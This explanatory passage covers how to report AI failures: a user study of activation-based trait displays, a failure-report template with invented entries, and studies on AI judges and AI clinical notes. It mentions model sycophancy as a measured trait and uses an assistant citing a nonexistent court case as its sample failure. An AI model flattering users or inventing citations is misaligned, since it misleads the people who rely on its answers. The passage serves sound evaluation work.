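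*Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) tested a display of a model's internal activity. Its 246 participants predicted how strongly a small open model would show six traits, such as empathy and sycophancy, then talked to it for ten minutes and rated the same traits. The researchers compared both sets of ratings with scores they calculated from the model's internal activity. Without a display, participants' ratings were further from the scores after the conversation than before it.

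In a second session, some participants saw the scores in a chart. Their ratings were about a third of a standard deviation closer to the model's average scores than the ratings of participants who saw no chart. A chart that updated during the conversation worked better than a fixed one. But the chart showed the same kind of score that the researchers used to judge the ratings, so part of the improvement may come from participants reading the scores off the chart.

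The scores may also differ from what users mean by a trait. One participant found the chatbot "very kind and empathetic", although its empathy score was negative on every turn. Karny and colleagues count this as the participant's error, but someone who judges a chatbot by what it writes could reasonably disagree. The experiment did not measure failure rates, so it is only indirect evidence that such displays would help people estimate them.

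### A template for reporting a failure

A report of a failure can include a vivid example without misleading readers if it also gives the count, the denominator, the selection method and the severity. The entries below are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Example | The assistant cited a court case that does not exist. |
| Count | 6 answers with an invented case |
| Denominator | 2,000 answers to legal questions, all from one model version in March |
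| Selection method | Random sample in which every legal answer had a 1 in 500 chance of selection; two lawyers checked each answer |
| Severity | 2 could have led to a false court filing; 4 were easy to spot and did little harm |

These figures give a failure rate of 0.3%, with a 95% interval from about 0.1% to 0.7%. If the example came from a complaint or a news story and nobody knows the number of uses, the report should put "unknown" under denominator. For a red-team finding, the denominator is the number of attempts, and the report should describe under selection method how the testers chose them.

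The report should also say who judged the answers. In *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026), a panel of AI judges caught 97.4% of the translation errors that the author identified, but also flagged many acceptable translations. The paper therefore treats the panel's error rate as a guide for human review, not as a final figure.

Nobody has yet shown that the proposed template improves readers' estimates, but evaluators already collect most of the information it covers. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used an AI to draft 7,545 clinic notes and evaluated 356 of them (4.7%). They checked separately for wrongly included material, omissions, hallucinations and bias, and rated each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do to a patient if uncorrected. To apply the results to all 7,545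 notes, a reader would also need to know how the physicians chose the 356.
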